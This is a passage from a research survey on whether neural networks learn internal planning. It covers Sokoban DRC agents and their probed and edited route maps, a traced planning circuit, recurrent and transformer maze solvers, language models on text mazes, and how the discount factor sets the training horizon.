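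The FAR.AI results also suggest that the two designs differ more in how fast they learn than in what they eventually learn. After 100 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 95.4% of ordinary test levels and 47.9% of medium-difficulty ones. The ResNet took a billion steps to reach 95.4% on ordinary levels, and by then it solved 50.0% of the medium ones. If the DRC had learned to search and the ResNet had learned only heuristics, we would expect the DRC to do clearly better on harder levels once the two were equally good at ordinary ones.

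FAR.AI's learning curves agreed with the originals for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, but not for DRC(1,1), whose training was less stable. The 33.5-point gap came from this smaller network, so it warrants caution.

### More boxes and more time

Guez and colleagues tested whether agents trained on levels with four boxes could solve levels with up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). I2A had lost 34% in the same kind of test. The experiment did not compare the agents with a simple rule, such as handling one box at a time, which might also work until the boxes get in each other's way.

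Guez and colleagues also gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level. This improved the DRC networks' performance on medium levels by about 5% but did not improve a plain LSTM's. They concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy that it refines by repeating the same computation.

However, the LSTM is a weak control because it played much worse than the DRC, so it may have had no useful strategy to refine. The choice of levels may also have favoured the DRC. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept levels that a DRC(1,1) had failed ten times with its memory erased before every move. That probably favours levels where memory and extra computation help.

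In FAR.AI's replication, six thinking steps raised DRC(3,3)'s success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond sixteen. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them. The benefit was larger on levels whose shortest solutions were longer, as one would expect if the agent were planning, but it did not correlate with the number of positions that A* had to examine. The agent may search differently from A*, or it may improve a route by heuristics without comparing alternatives. DRC(1,1) also benefited from thinking steps, but more of them did not enable it to solve levels with longer solutions.

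The two extreme designs, DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), make the result harder to interpret. Five thinking steps give both agents 45 extra layer updates, but Bush and colleagues found that the steps added 5.3% to the medium levels solved by DRC(9,1) and only 0.8% to those solved by DRC(1,9), the agent built around repetition. With one agent of each design, the difference could be chance, but it shows that the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much an agent plans.

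### The missing internal test

All of the evidence in the 2019 paper is behavioural. Later researchers have found plans inside DRC agents, but Bush and colleagues, the FAR.AI team, and Rusch and colleagues all trained theirs on the full set of 900,000 levels. Anokhin and colleagues changed the network but not the number of levels. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the level-count experiment and then looked inside the networks. Bush and colleagues left the effect of training conditions on planning to future work.

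The small network trained on 10,000 levels would be the most informative one to examine. It might have memorised moves for its training levels, or it might form plans that are reliable on familiar levels and fail on new ones. Either could produce a gap of 33.5 points. To tell them apart, an experimenter could probe for plans on both training and test levels, then edit those plans to see whether the agent's later moves change. The FAR.AI team found short-range plans in a DRC(1,1) trained on all 900,000 levels, so a small network can form plans at least when it has enough levels to learn from.

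## Plans found inside Sokoban agents

The 2019 experiments showed that DRC agents behave like planners, but not whether they contain plans. Bush and colleagues looked for plans in a DRC(3,3) agent trained for 250 million steps, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. Their procedure was to find a stored plan with linear probes, watch how it forms, and edit it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Researchers at FAR.AI ran a similar study at about the same time and then traced part of the planning algorithm in the network's weights.

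### A plan stored as a map

The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, so Bush and colleagues guessed that its plan would have that layout too. They gave every square two labels. The agent approach direction is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the next box to leave the square will go. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never.

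Here is a made-up level with an agent (A), a box (B) and a target (T). The right-hand side shows the directions in which the box is pushed, with a dot for "never".

```
level            box push directions

. A . . .        . . . . .
. B . . .        . v . . .
. . . . .        . v . . .
. . . T .        . > > . .
```

The agent pushes the box down twice, walks round to its left side and pushes it right twice.

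Bush and colleagues labelled the squares from 3,000 finished levels and trained probes to predict a square's labels from the 32 numbers one layer stores for that square. On new levels, probes on the second layer predicted the four push directions with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93. For approach directions, probes on the third layer scored 0.80 to 0.84.

Probes given one square of the raw board scored 0 for three of the four push directions. This baseline is easy to beat because the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about where a box will go. A fairer baseline that also included the eight neighbouring squares scored about 0.4, while probes given the same nine squares of the agent's memory scored at least 0.93.

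Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes that read an entire layer predicted those actions only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The agent therefore seems to store where it and the boxes will go, but not when each move will happen.

### How routes form and change

Bush and colleagues could decode the map after each of the network's three rounds per move. Over five thinking steps, the map predicted the agent's later behaviour more and more accurately.

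In levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. They compare this to parallelized bidirectional search. Growing a route from both ends takes about half as many rounds as growing it from one end. The method suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start, but many other problems lack obvious end points.

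Some routes changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one level, the first route pushed a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have sealed the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few rounds, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced the first one. In other levels, two routes led to the same target until one switched to a free target. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a route partway through a level, the route changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to the shorter route in three of the five examples they show. They suspect the agent stops looking for alternatives once a route is complete.

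These are selected examples, and Bush and colleagues call the evidence qualitative. They often write that the agent "realizes" a route will fail, but the decoded maps only show one route replacing another. The agent may also handle conflicts unreliably. In one level from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the FAR.AI study, a similar agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

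A more systematic test used levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor and another pair at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The choice at the mouth was always the same, and only the distance to its consequence varied. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was fourteen.

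The delay alone could reflect the slow spread of information across the board, but the decoded maps provide more evidence. In five examples with the longest corridor, a path grew backward from the far end during the thinking steps, and the agent's first planned push changed after the path reached the corridor's entrance.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. In one set the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and in the other it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. When the researchers didn't interfere, the agent took the shorter option.

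At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the memory of each square on the short route. They also marked the start of the long route with the direction of travel until the agent or box had made that move. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random ones of similar size.

| Layer edited | Walking: probe | Walking: random | Pushing: probe | Pushing: random |
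|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of random edits for walking varied greatly, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five random probes. The clearest comparison is for pushing at the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

The edits marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. Maps decoded four steps into a level show the new route. The edits worked less well without the "never" marks, especially for walking. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and relies less on avoidance when it plans routes for boxes.

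Another experiment comes closer to a causal test of evaluation. Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed when it moved immediately but mostly solved when given thinking steps. They edited the memory at the corridor's mouth to indicate that the agent would step into the corridor there. The agent then pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved levels it would otherwise have failed. The edit concerned a later step of the agent's path but changed an earlier push, which would not happen if the network merely stored a route and followed it.

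The edit worked well at the second layer, but marking the box itself with the correct push did no better than random there. At the third layer, marking the box worked much better than marking the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans at the second layer or between the second and third.

### When plans appear during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy, because the labels depend on how that copy behaves. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without them.

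The two measures rose together. Thinking steps helped reliably only once probes could read the map well, and they helped more in copies whose maps improved more during the extra rounds. One would expect this if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan.

But all the copies came from a single training run, and an agent improves at many things in its first 50 million steps, so two unrelated abilities could rise together. A stronger test would train many agents and check whether those that develop maps late are also late to benefit from thinking steps.

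In the FAR.AI study, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million steps, then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly shrank on medium ones, even though the agent's overall performance kept improving. The researchers speculate that the agent got better at judging for itself when to take extra time, so a smaller benefit late in training need not mean that an agent plans less.

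### Other networks and another game

In appendices, Bush and colleagues repeated the procedure on their DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) agents. They could read maps from both and steer both. Thinking steps barely helped DRC(1,9) solve more levels, but its map still became more accurate during them, so its plan evidently improved.

In DRC(9,1), probes read box directions well at layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own directions at layers 8 and 9, so the agent may plan the pushes first and then its own path. Probes for box directions were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to those directions worked much better at layer 6. Probe accuracy therefore does not reliably show which layer determines the plan.

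Bush and colleagues also found maps in a 24-block ResNet, which has no memory between moves. The map of box directions became easier to read up to about layer 10, and the map of the agent's own directions up to about layer 16. Edits worked well at the first layer, even though the maps were easier to read in later layers. Bush and colleagues guess that the network forms a rough plan at the first layer and refines it afterwards. They show this process in only four levels, and in two of them the network had not reached a working plan by layer 10.

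A ResNet trained by the FAR.AI team also contained a readable map. Their probe had an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for their DRC(3,3), although the two scores come from different sets of levels. The ResNet computes its map from scratch at every move, so it does not improve the map over time as the DRC does. An agent therefore does not need memory between moves to represent a long-range plan, though such memory lets it keep working on the same plan.

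Evidence from outside Sokoban is much weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes could hardly decode the approach-direction label that had worked in Sokoban. After trying other labels, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The predicted squares often formed a path to a nearby pill or an edible ghost.

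They describe these results as "very preliminary". They chose the label after finding that it worked, and they report no interventions. The agent may plan toward a nearby goal instead of a fixed number of steps ahead, in which case their label would match its plan only roughly.

### Fifty steps ahead

The FAR.AI team trained its DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps and tested its probes on hard levels. The probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an ordinary training level is 30 steps long.

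To test causation, the team edited the memory of a single square to send a box or the agent in a different direction. Over 24,000 tests, edits to box directions worked 49.3% of the time, and edits to the agent's own directions worked 7.1% of the time. Many of the failed box edits would have pushed a box against a wall that it later had to leave. The team also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without creating such an obvious dead end. By this measure, the rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

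The 20.7% is hard to compare with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved by editing the agent's path, because the tests differed. Bush and colleagues used simple levels and edited the entire short path at every step, while the FAR.AI team edited one square in a hard level. The FAR.AI test also included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and the agent's own directions matter only when it is walking without pushing one.

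Some edits failed, perhaps because the agent evaluates plans and avoids pushes that lead to dead ends, or because it had learned a simple rule against pushing boxes into walls. When the team forced the agent onto a bad route and then stopped interfering, it usually worked out a better route and took it.

### Pacing

The FAR.AI agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The team counted 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. They proposed that the agent paces to get more rounds of computation before it makes a push it can't undo.

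The state of the map supports this. On hard levels, the map's F1 score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without one. During loops the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them.

Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The team also replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps following the path it would have taken after the loop.

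The team then trained new agents with a "wait" action. Waiting carried a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1, while moving still carried a penalty of 0.1, and the team trained three agents at each waiting penalty. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited. The total time they spent waiting or looping stayed roughly the same, so they were mostly replacing loops with waits. This is strong evidence that training rewards looping because it provides time, since the agents switched to a way of getting time that carried a smaller penalty. The measurements of the map suggest what they use the time for.

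Some loops are probably accidents. In a hand-built level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps right, came back and went left. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop also performed poorly, so the network may not represent looping as a distinct activity.

### The circuit that builds the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the FAR.AI agent's weights to find out how it builds its map. Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, so the agent has 96 channels. They inspected every channel and identified 59 path channels, which store future movements of boxes, the agent or both. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

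To check the channel labels, the researchers erased what channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

Edits to the path channels also worked better than edits based on probes, scoring 86.3% against 82.5% for boxes and 53.2% against 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also used channels that correlated with the plan but did not control it.

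The algorithm relies on kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square to combine information from that square and its neighbours. It works as follows:

1. **Start.** Kernels that read the picture of the board place short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extend.** Plan extension kernels lengthen these pieces with each round, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it.
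3. **Stop.** Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that keep routes from running past or through them.
4. **Backtrack.** If a route hits a wall, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. This erases the last part of the route and lets an alternative grow from an earlier junction.
5. **Choose.** If two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.
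6. **Act.** The box routes feed into the agent's own path. Other channels pick out the direction on the agent's current square, and the network outputs that move.

Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network keeps the later move in a separate long-term channel, where it does not compete with the earlier one. After the first box has moved, the later move passes into a short-term channel.

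Taufeeque and colleagues tested individual steps of this account. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In another level, they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones. The network no longer backtracked, and its planned route went straight through the wall.

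The account also helped Taufeeque and colleagues improve the agent. The earlier FAR.AI study had adapted the network to larger boards by replacing its output layer, but the network still failed on zigzag levels of 16×16 squares or more, however much computation time it had. When they multiplied the strength of the extension kernels by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, and with a factor of 1.4 it solved a 40×40 level. This is good evidence that they had correctly identified what the kernels do.

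They found the same kinds of extension and suppression kernels in four other trained networks. The account is still incomplete, and they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

### Does the agent really search?

The FAR.AI researchers have changed their view on whether the agent searches. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. They had found no sign that it held several plans at once, and no stored value for each plan. Probes could predict the agent's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent would step on. In later slides titled *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, which implies that it does search.

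The circuit answers the first objection, because it holds two competing routes for a box and then suppresses one. It is less clear whether the circuit evaluates the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in the path channels to a value function, an estimate of how good each option is, but according to the slides the network has only "sort of a value function". Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the stronger route wins. These values don't account for a route's length, even though every step reduces the reward. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and built-in preferences for some directions decide ties.

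Search does not require a separate score for each route. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, explores all routes one step at a time and takes the first to reach the goal, so it finds the shortest without scoring any of them. The Sokoban network does something similar but less exact. For a single box, it considers several routes, drops those that hit walls and keeps one that connects the box to its target, which counts as search in a modest sense.

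It is much less certain that the network compares complete solutions to a level. Sokoban is hard mainly because moving one box can make it impossible to move another, but the examples of backtracking and choice that Taufeeque and colleagues trace in detail each involve only one box. The best evidence that the agent accounts for such conflicts is the corridor experiment, in which editing the agent's future path changed an earlier push. But the network could produce the same result without comparing complete plans if it had learned not to leave a box on a square that its path must cross.

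## Recurrent networks trained on small mazes

Mazes are simpler than Sokoban because nothing moves and every step can be reversed. They are also easy to enlarge, so researchers can train a network on small mazes and check whether it solves much bigger ones by computing for longer.

### One block applied many times

The networks in these experiments receive a picture of a maze and return a picture with only the route marked. An encoder p turns the maze x into a grid of features. A block r of four layers then transforms the grid m times, always with the same weights, and the output layers h turn the result into a route:

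f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x))).

The experimenter fixes m during training and can raise it afterwards. Each layer combines a pixel's features with those of its immediate neighbours, so one application of the block, called an iteration, carries information at most four pixels. If the correct turn at a fork depends on a wall 40 pixels away, the network needs about ten iterations before that wall can affect its output at the fork.

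More iterations could therefore allow more search, because the network can compute where each turning leads before it selects a route. But as with thinking steps in Sokoban, they could also only give information time to spread. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) distinguishes problems that need more rounds of computation from problems that are merely larger, but a larger maze usually needs more rounds too.

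Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained such networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. These sizes count walls and doorways, so a 9×9 maze has 5×5 rooms. For comparison, they trained feed-forward networks, which have the same kind of layers but separate weights for each. They matched the two kinds of network by effective depth, which counts a repeated layer every time it runs. The table gives the percentage of the larger mazes that each kind solved.

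| Effective depth | Recurrent | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| 28 | 20.0 | 14.7 |
| 36 | 23.0 | 17.7 |
| 44 | 29.7 | 22.5 |

Recurrent and feed-forward networks both solved more than 97% of new mazes of the training size, so the difference between them appears only on larger mazes. The difference is modest, and part of it may come from the scoring, because Schwarzschild and colleagues scored a recurrent network on its most confident iteration, whereas a feed-forward network has only one output.

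Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes. Running them for five more iterations, which a feed-forward network cannot do, raised this to over 70%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also looked at the output after each iteration. In one small maze, the network had marked two routes out of the start by the fourth iteration, and by the seventh only the correct one was left. This looks like a search, but a network that only erased wrong turns would produce similar pictures. By the ninth iteration, a few pixels were wrong again.

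### From 9×9 to 801×801

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this kind of decline overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the original maze back into the block at every iteration, so the network always has access to it. With the second, progressive loss, training runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the result as a new starting point, and rewards a correct answer after a further random number of iterations. The network therefore can't learn steps that work only at, say, the fifth iteration.

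They again trained on 9×9 mazes, with at most 30 iterations. On 59×59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% on average, and networks with recall alone solved 83%. Without recall, no network could solve mazes of this size. With 2,000 iterations, the best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show solved 801×801 mazes, which took 20,000 iterations.

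Bansal and colleagues then ran networks on one maze for 50 iterations and replaced their features with those from a different maze. Networks with recall recovered and solved the original maze. They also recovered when the researchers set all the features to zero. The networks had evidently learned a procedure that works from many starting points, rather than just memorizing answers.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) retested one of the released networks on 32 mazes of each size. On average, a pixel reached its final answer after 6.2 iterations in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes, so the number of iterations needed grew roughly with the width of the maze. The network solved every 9×9 maze at every iteration from 25 to 120, with no sign of overthinking.

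Not every training run produces such a network. *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) repeated the training with ten seeds and tested on 59×59 mazes. The networks solved 91% of the mazes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Nine runs that solved nearly every maze and one that solved very few would give roughly these figures.

### Testing more than size

None of these mazes contained a loop, so there was only one route between any two squares, and the start was always a dead end with a single open neighbour. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied both features, as well as maze size, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*.

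They tested two existing networks, each with 0.78 million weights and trained on the same 50,000 mazes. DT-Net is the best of Bansal and colleagues' maze networks. PI-Net, from a 2022 paper by Anil and colleagues, is an implicit network, whose answer is defined as the state where further iterations change nothing.

On mazes larger than those in training but of the same kind, DT-Net with 3,000 iterations solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. PI-Net did almost as well up to 59×59 but got worse at larger sizes, and it did not improve with more than 1,000 iterations.

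Next, Knutson and colleagues let the start be any square, so that it could have several open neighbours. On 9×9 mazes, the size both networks had trained on, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. More iterations did not help. The failure rate stayed about the same as mazes grew, but it rose with the number of open neighbours around the start. Many of the mistakes were at the start square or right next to it, probably because every start in training had exactly one open neighbour and training did not penalise a network for relying on that.

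To add loops, they removed each remaining wall with probability p, which they call percolation. Both networks' accuracy dropped quickly as p rose, and running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not change its answers.

Bansal and colleagues had proposed that their networks succeeded because the computation settles into a fixed state, and Knutson and colleagues also tested this explanation. PI-Net reached a fixed state on every maze tested but failed to solve some large ones. DT-Net solved all its mazes but usually ended up alternating between two internal states, as it did on 98 of 100 mazes at 59×59. Reaching a fixed state is therefore a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

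### Dead-end filling by hand

DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops suggested that it was using dead-end filling, the simple maze algorithm mentioned earlier. The network often left the whole loop in its answer, and dead-end filling makes the same mistake. In each round, the algorithm closes every square that has fewer than two open neighbours, unless the square is the start or the exit.

It is easy to try on the first six-room maze from the beginning, where the start is D and the exit is F.

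```
maze             after round 1    after round 2    after round 3

A --- B --- C    A --- B          A
|                |                |
D --- E --- F    D --- E --- F    D --- E --- F    D --- E --- F
```

Filling closes room C first because it has only one door. That leaves B with one door, so B closes in the second round and A in the third, and only the route is left. In the changed maze, where the door between E and F is shut and C has a door to F, filling closes E in the first round and leaves the route D–A–B–C–F. The heuristic "move toward the exit" got stuck in this maze.

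Now open both doors.

```
A --- B --- C
|           |
D --- E --- F
```

Every room has two doors, so the algorithm never closes a room. It returns all six, although the shortest route is still D–E–F. Running more rounds doesn't change the result, just as more iterations made no difference to DT-Net.

Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling and DT-Net on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and amounts of looping. The two gave identical outputs 98.8% of the time, including the wrong answers. Identical errors are much stronger evidence of a shared method than identical successes, because every correct method gives the same answer on a maze with one route. Knutson and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the network's intermediate steps resemble the algorithm's. PI-Net's outputs matched less often, but usually looked like the result of dead-end filling with a few stretches missing.

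DT-Net differs from dead-end filling in at least two ways. Dead-end filling works when the start has several neighbours, as room D does above, but DT-Net failed on 28% of the 9×9 mazes in the test with such starts. Dead-end filling also only closes squares, so if features swapped in from another maze had closed part of the true route, it could not reopen it. Networks trained the way DT-Net was evidently can. DT-Net behaves like dead-end filling on mazes with a dead-end start, but nobody has shown exactly what it has learned.

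### Does dead-end filling count as search?

Dead-end filling arguably counts as search. The correct turn at each fork depends on what lies many steps away, and the algorithm works this out. Under Saparov and colleagues' definition of lookahead, a solver can make a choice by following every wrong path to its end. Dead-end filling does this for all the wrong paths at once, working back from their far ends. It also accepts any start and exit, so it is not tied to one goal.

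But the algorithm only removes squares that can't belong to any route. It never forms or evaluates a candidate route, so it is better described as a reliable procedure that makes search unnecessary. It can't choose between two ways around a loop because it has no measure of length. The Sokoban network discussed earlier does more, since it can represent two competing routes for a box and suppress one.

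DT-Net didn't need to learn anything beyond dead-end filling, because each training maze had only one route and there was nothing to compare. Filling is also about as simple as a correct method can be. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with 18 adjustable numbers, which scores how well each square fits with its neighbours and changes squares to improve the score. After 0.13 seconds of training, it solved every test maze in a set of 30×30 single-route mazes, and its weights describe a form of dead-end filling. They needed an extended version for a set where many routes can tie for shortest, and they caution against using such easily solved puzzles to judge reasoning methods.

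Network size hardly matters on single-route mazes either. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), networks with between 9,000 and 128,000 weights all solved about 99% of the same 30×30 set, excluding runs that failed to learn. These mazes therefore can't be used to test whether larger networks are more likely to learn to search.

### Retraining on mazes with loops

The obvious remedy is to put loops in the training mazes, so that dead-end filling no longer scores perfectly. Under Hubinger and colleagues' argument, this kind of variety should help because it makes the shared rule fail. Knutson and colleagues kept the size at 9×9, varied p, and trained networks from scratch on each mixture. They used three designs: DT-Net, a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, and a 30-layer feed-forward network with 8.9 million weights. They then tested every network on mazes that varied widely in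 size and amount of looping.

Raising p from 0 to 0.01 caused a jump in overall accuracy, particularly for DT-Net. Even this small p puts at least one loop in about 15% of mazes. A 5×5 grid of rooms has 40 places for a door, and a maze without loops uses 24 of them, leaving 16 that each open with probability 0.01.

As p rose further, the networks solved more of the test mazes overall but became worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. Only the DT-Net trained entirely on loop-free mazes solved the larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the loops pushed DT-Net toward a different class of algorithms, which it learned only approximately. They could not match the retrained networks' outputs to any algorithm.

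So removing the shortcut did not produce a general search. One possible reason is that finding the shortest route among several is harder to learn. Another is that the feedback was less clear, because the training answer marks only one route when two tie for shortest. The experiment also seems to have used only one final run for each design and value of p, and runs can differ considerably, as Esteves and colleagues found. The large jump at p = 0.01 is probably real, but the smaller differences between designs are less certain. Knutson and colleagues did not report retraining on varied start squares, so it is unknown whether that failure would have been easier to fix.

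Changing the feedback more directly has not worked either. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* describes recurrent networks that learned to imitate the steps of standard search algorithms on mazes, but extrapolated worse than networks trained only on final answers and failed on mazes with a different structure.

### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

Transformers can learn to solve mazes written as text. The input lists every pair of connected squares in random order, then the start and the target, and the network outputs the route one square at a time. Maze sizes in this work count only rooms.

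Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained a 12-layer network on mazes with forks. The network wrote the exact route for 82.4% of loop-free 6×6 mazes. Linear probes trained on its activations at a single position, the marker just before the route, could reconstruct nearly the whole maze by the second layer. The maze became readable from the activations during the stretches of training when the network improved most. A smaller network, trained only on corridors without forks, never developed a clear map of the maze.

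Having a map of the maze did not ensure that the network could plan a valid route. On 7×7 mazes, which were larger than those it had trained on, the 12-layer network reached the target in 98.4% of its answers, but only 29.7% of its routes avoided going through walls. Even on 6×6 mazes, it was weakest at the first move, which it got right 86.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a randomly chosen square along the route. The first move often requires a choice between branches, while most later squares only continue a corridor.

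Ivanitskiy and colleagues had no causal evidence that the network used its map. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found such evidence for two larger transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set that nobody has to choose in advance. In Terry, they found a single feature for each possible connection between squares. In Stan, each connection had two features, one specific to it and one shared by all connections.

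When Spies and colleagues switched on the feature for a missing connection, the network often drew its route as if the connection existed. Switching a feature off to remove a connection worked less well. In Stan, adding connections worked 35% of the time even with only the specific feature, and removing them never worked. The removal tests required mazes with one more connection than Stan's training mazes had, and Stan couldn't solve them. It could sometimes handle that many connections when the researchers added the last one by switching on its feature. This suggests that Stan failed because the text was too long, and that the rest of its procedure could handle somewhat denser mazes.

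These interventions show that the networks represent the maze and use that representation, but not how they choose a route from it. The project plan *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* had suggested that a transformer might discard dead ends in its early layers or build several paths in parallel, but neither study reports either behavior. Both studies trained their networks to predict one token at a time, whereas later work has trained maze transformers to predict several steps.

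### Language models on text mazes

In April 2026, Li, Zhu and colleagues tested four general-purpose language models on mazes in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek's chat model. The mazes ranged from 5×5 to 9×9 rooms and contained loops, and each model attempted 50 of each size. The researchers presented every maze both as a list of connections and as a grid of characters.

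Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek did much better on mazes given as lists than on mazes given as grids. When instructed to reason step by step first, Gemini solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes given as lists and 34% of those given as grids. On 9×9 mazes, it solved 42% and 14%. GPT-5-mini scored about 30% on 5×5 mazes in either form. All the scores are probably too low, because Li and colleagues counted only exact matches with one reference route, and a maze with loops can have several equally short routes.

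Written reasoning mattered just as much. On 5×5 mazes given as lists, Gemini solved 86% with it and 8% without it, while Claude solved 78% with it and none without it. The most common failure was to head straight for the target and ignore the walls, the same heuristic that fails in the changed six-room maze. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini which of two points was closer to a third, it wrote out a breadth-first search, and it wrote the search out again when they repeated the question.

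Gemini can therefore search in its chain of thought, but this is weak evidence about planning within a forward pass, and Li and colleagues did not examine any activations. The scores also don't measure what the best language models can do, since Flash, mini and Haiku are their makers' smaller and cheaper models.

Li and colleagues also trained copies of T5, an older and much smaller language model, on mazes of a single size. The copy trained on 5×5 mazes solved 80.6% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9.3% of 9×9 ones. Even the copy trained on 9×9 mazes solved only 53.7% of mazes that size. DT-Net extrapolated much further with far fewer weights, but its mazes had no loops, and its design let it repeat the same local rule for as long as a maze required.

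## Changing how far ahead the training signal reaches

The recurrent maze networks received the whole correct route at once during training, so their feedback was immediate even when the correct turn at a fork depended on a distant wall. A task's horizon can therefore mean either how far away the relevant information is or how long feedback is delayed, and the two can differ.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

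"Horizon" can mean the task's lookahead. It can also mean the training horizon, which is how far in the future a reward or error can be and still affect how training adjusts the present action. A third meaning is how late or how rarely feedback arrives.

How long feedback takes to arrive and how much lookahead a task requires can vary separately. If one of two buttons gives a reward after 100 steps, the feedback is slow, but an agent that has learned which button gives the reward doesn't need to look ahead. A chess student whose teacher grades every move gets immediate feedback on decisions that require a lot of lookahead.

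In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ sets the training horizon, because training favours a high discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r_k is the reward k steps from now. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait 30 steps for 10 points, and taking the 1 point rules out the 10.

| γ | Discounted value of 10 points in 30 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.40 | Wait |
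| 0.95 | 2.15 | Wait |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | Take 1 point now |
| 0 | 0 | Take 1 point now |

Every row uses the same puzzle, so the lookahead needed is the same, but training at 0.90 and below favours an agent that takes the first point.

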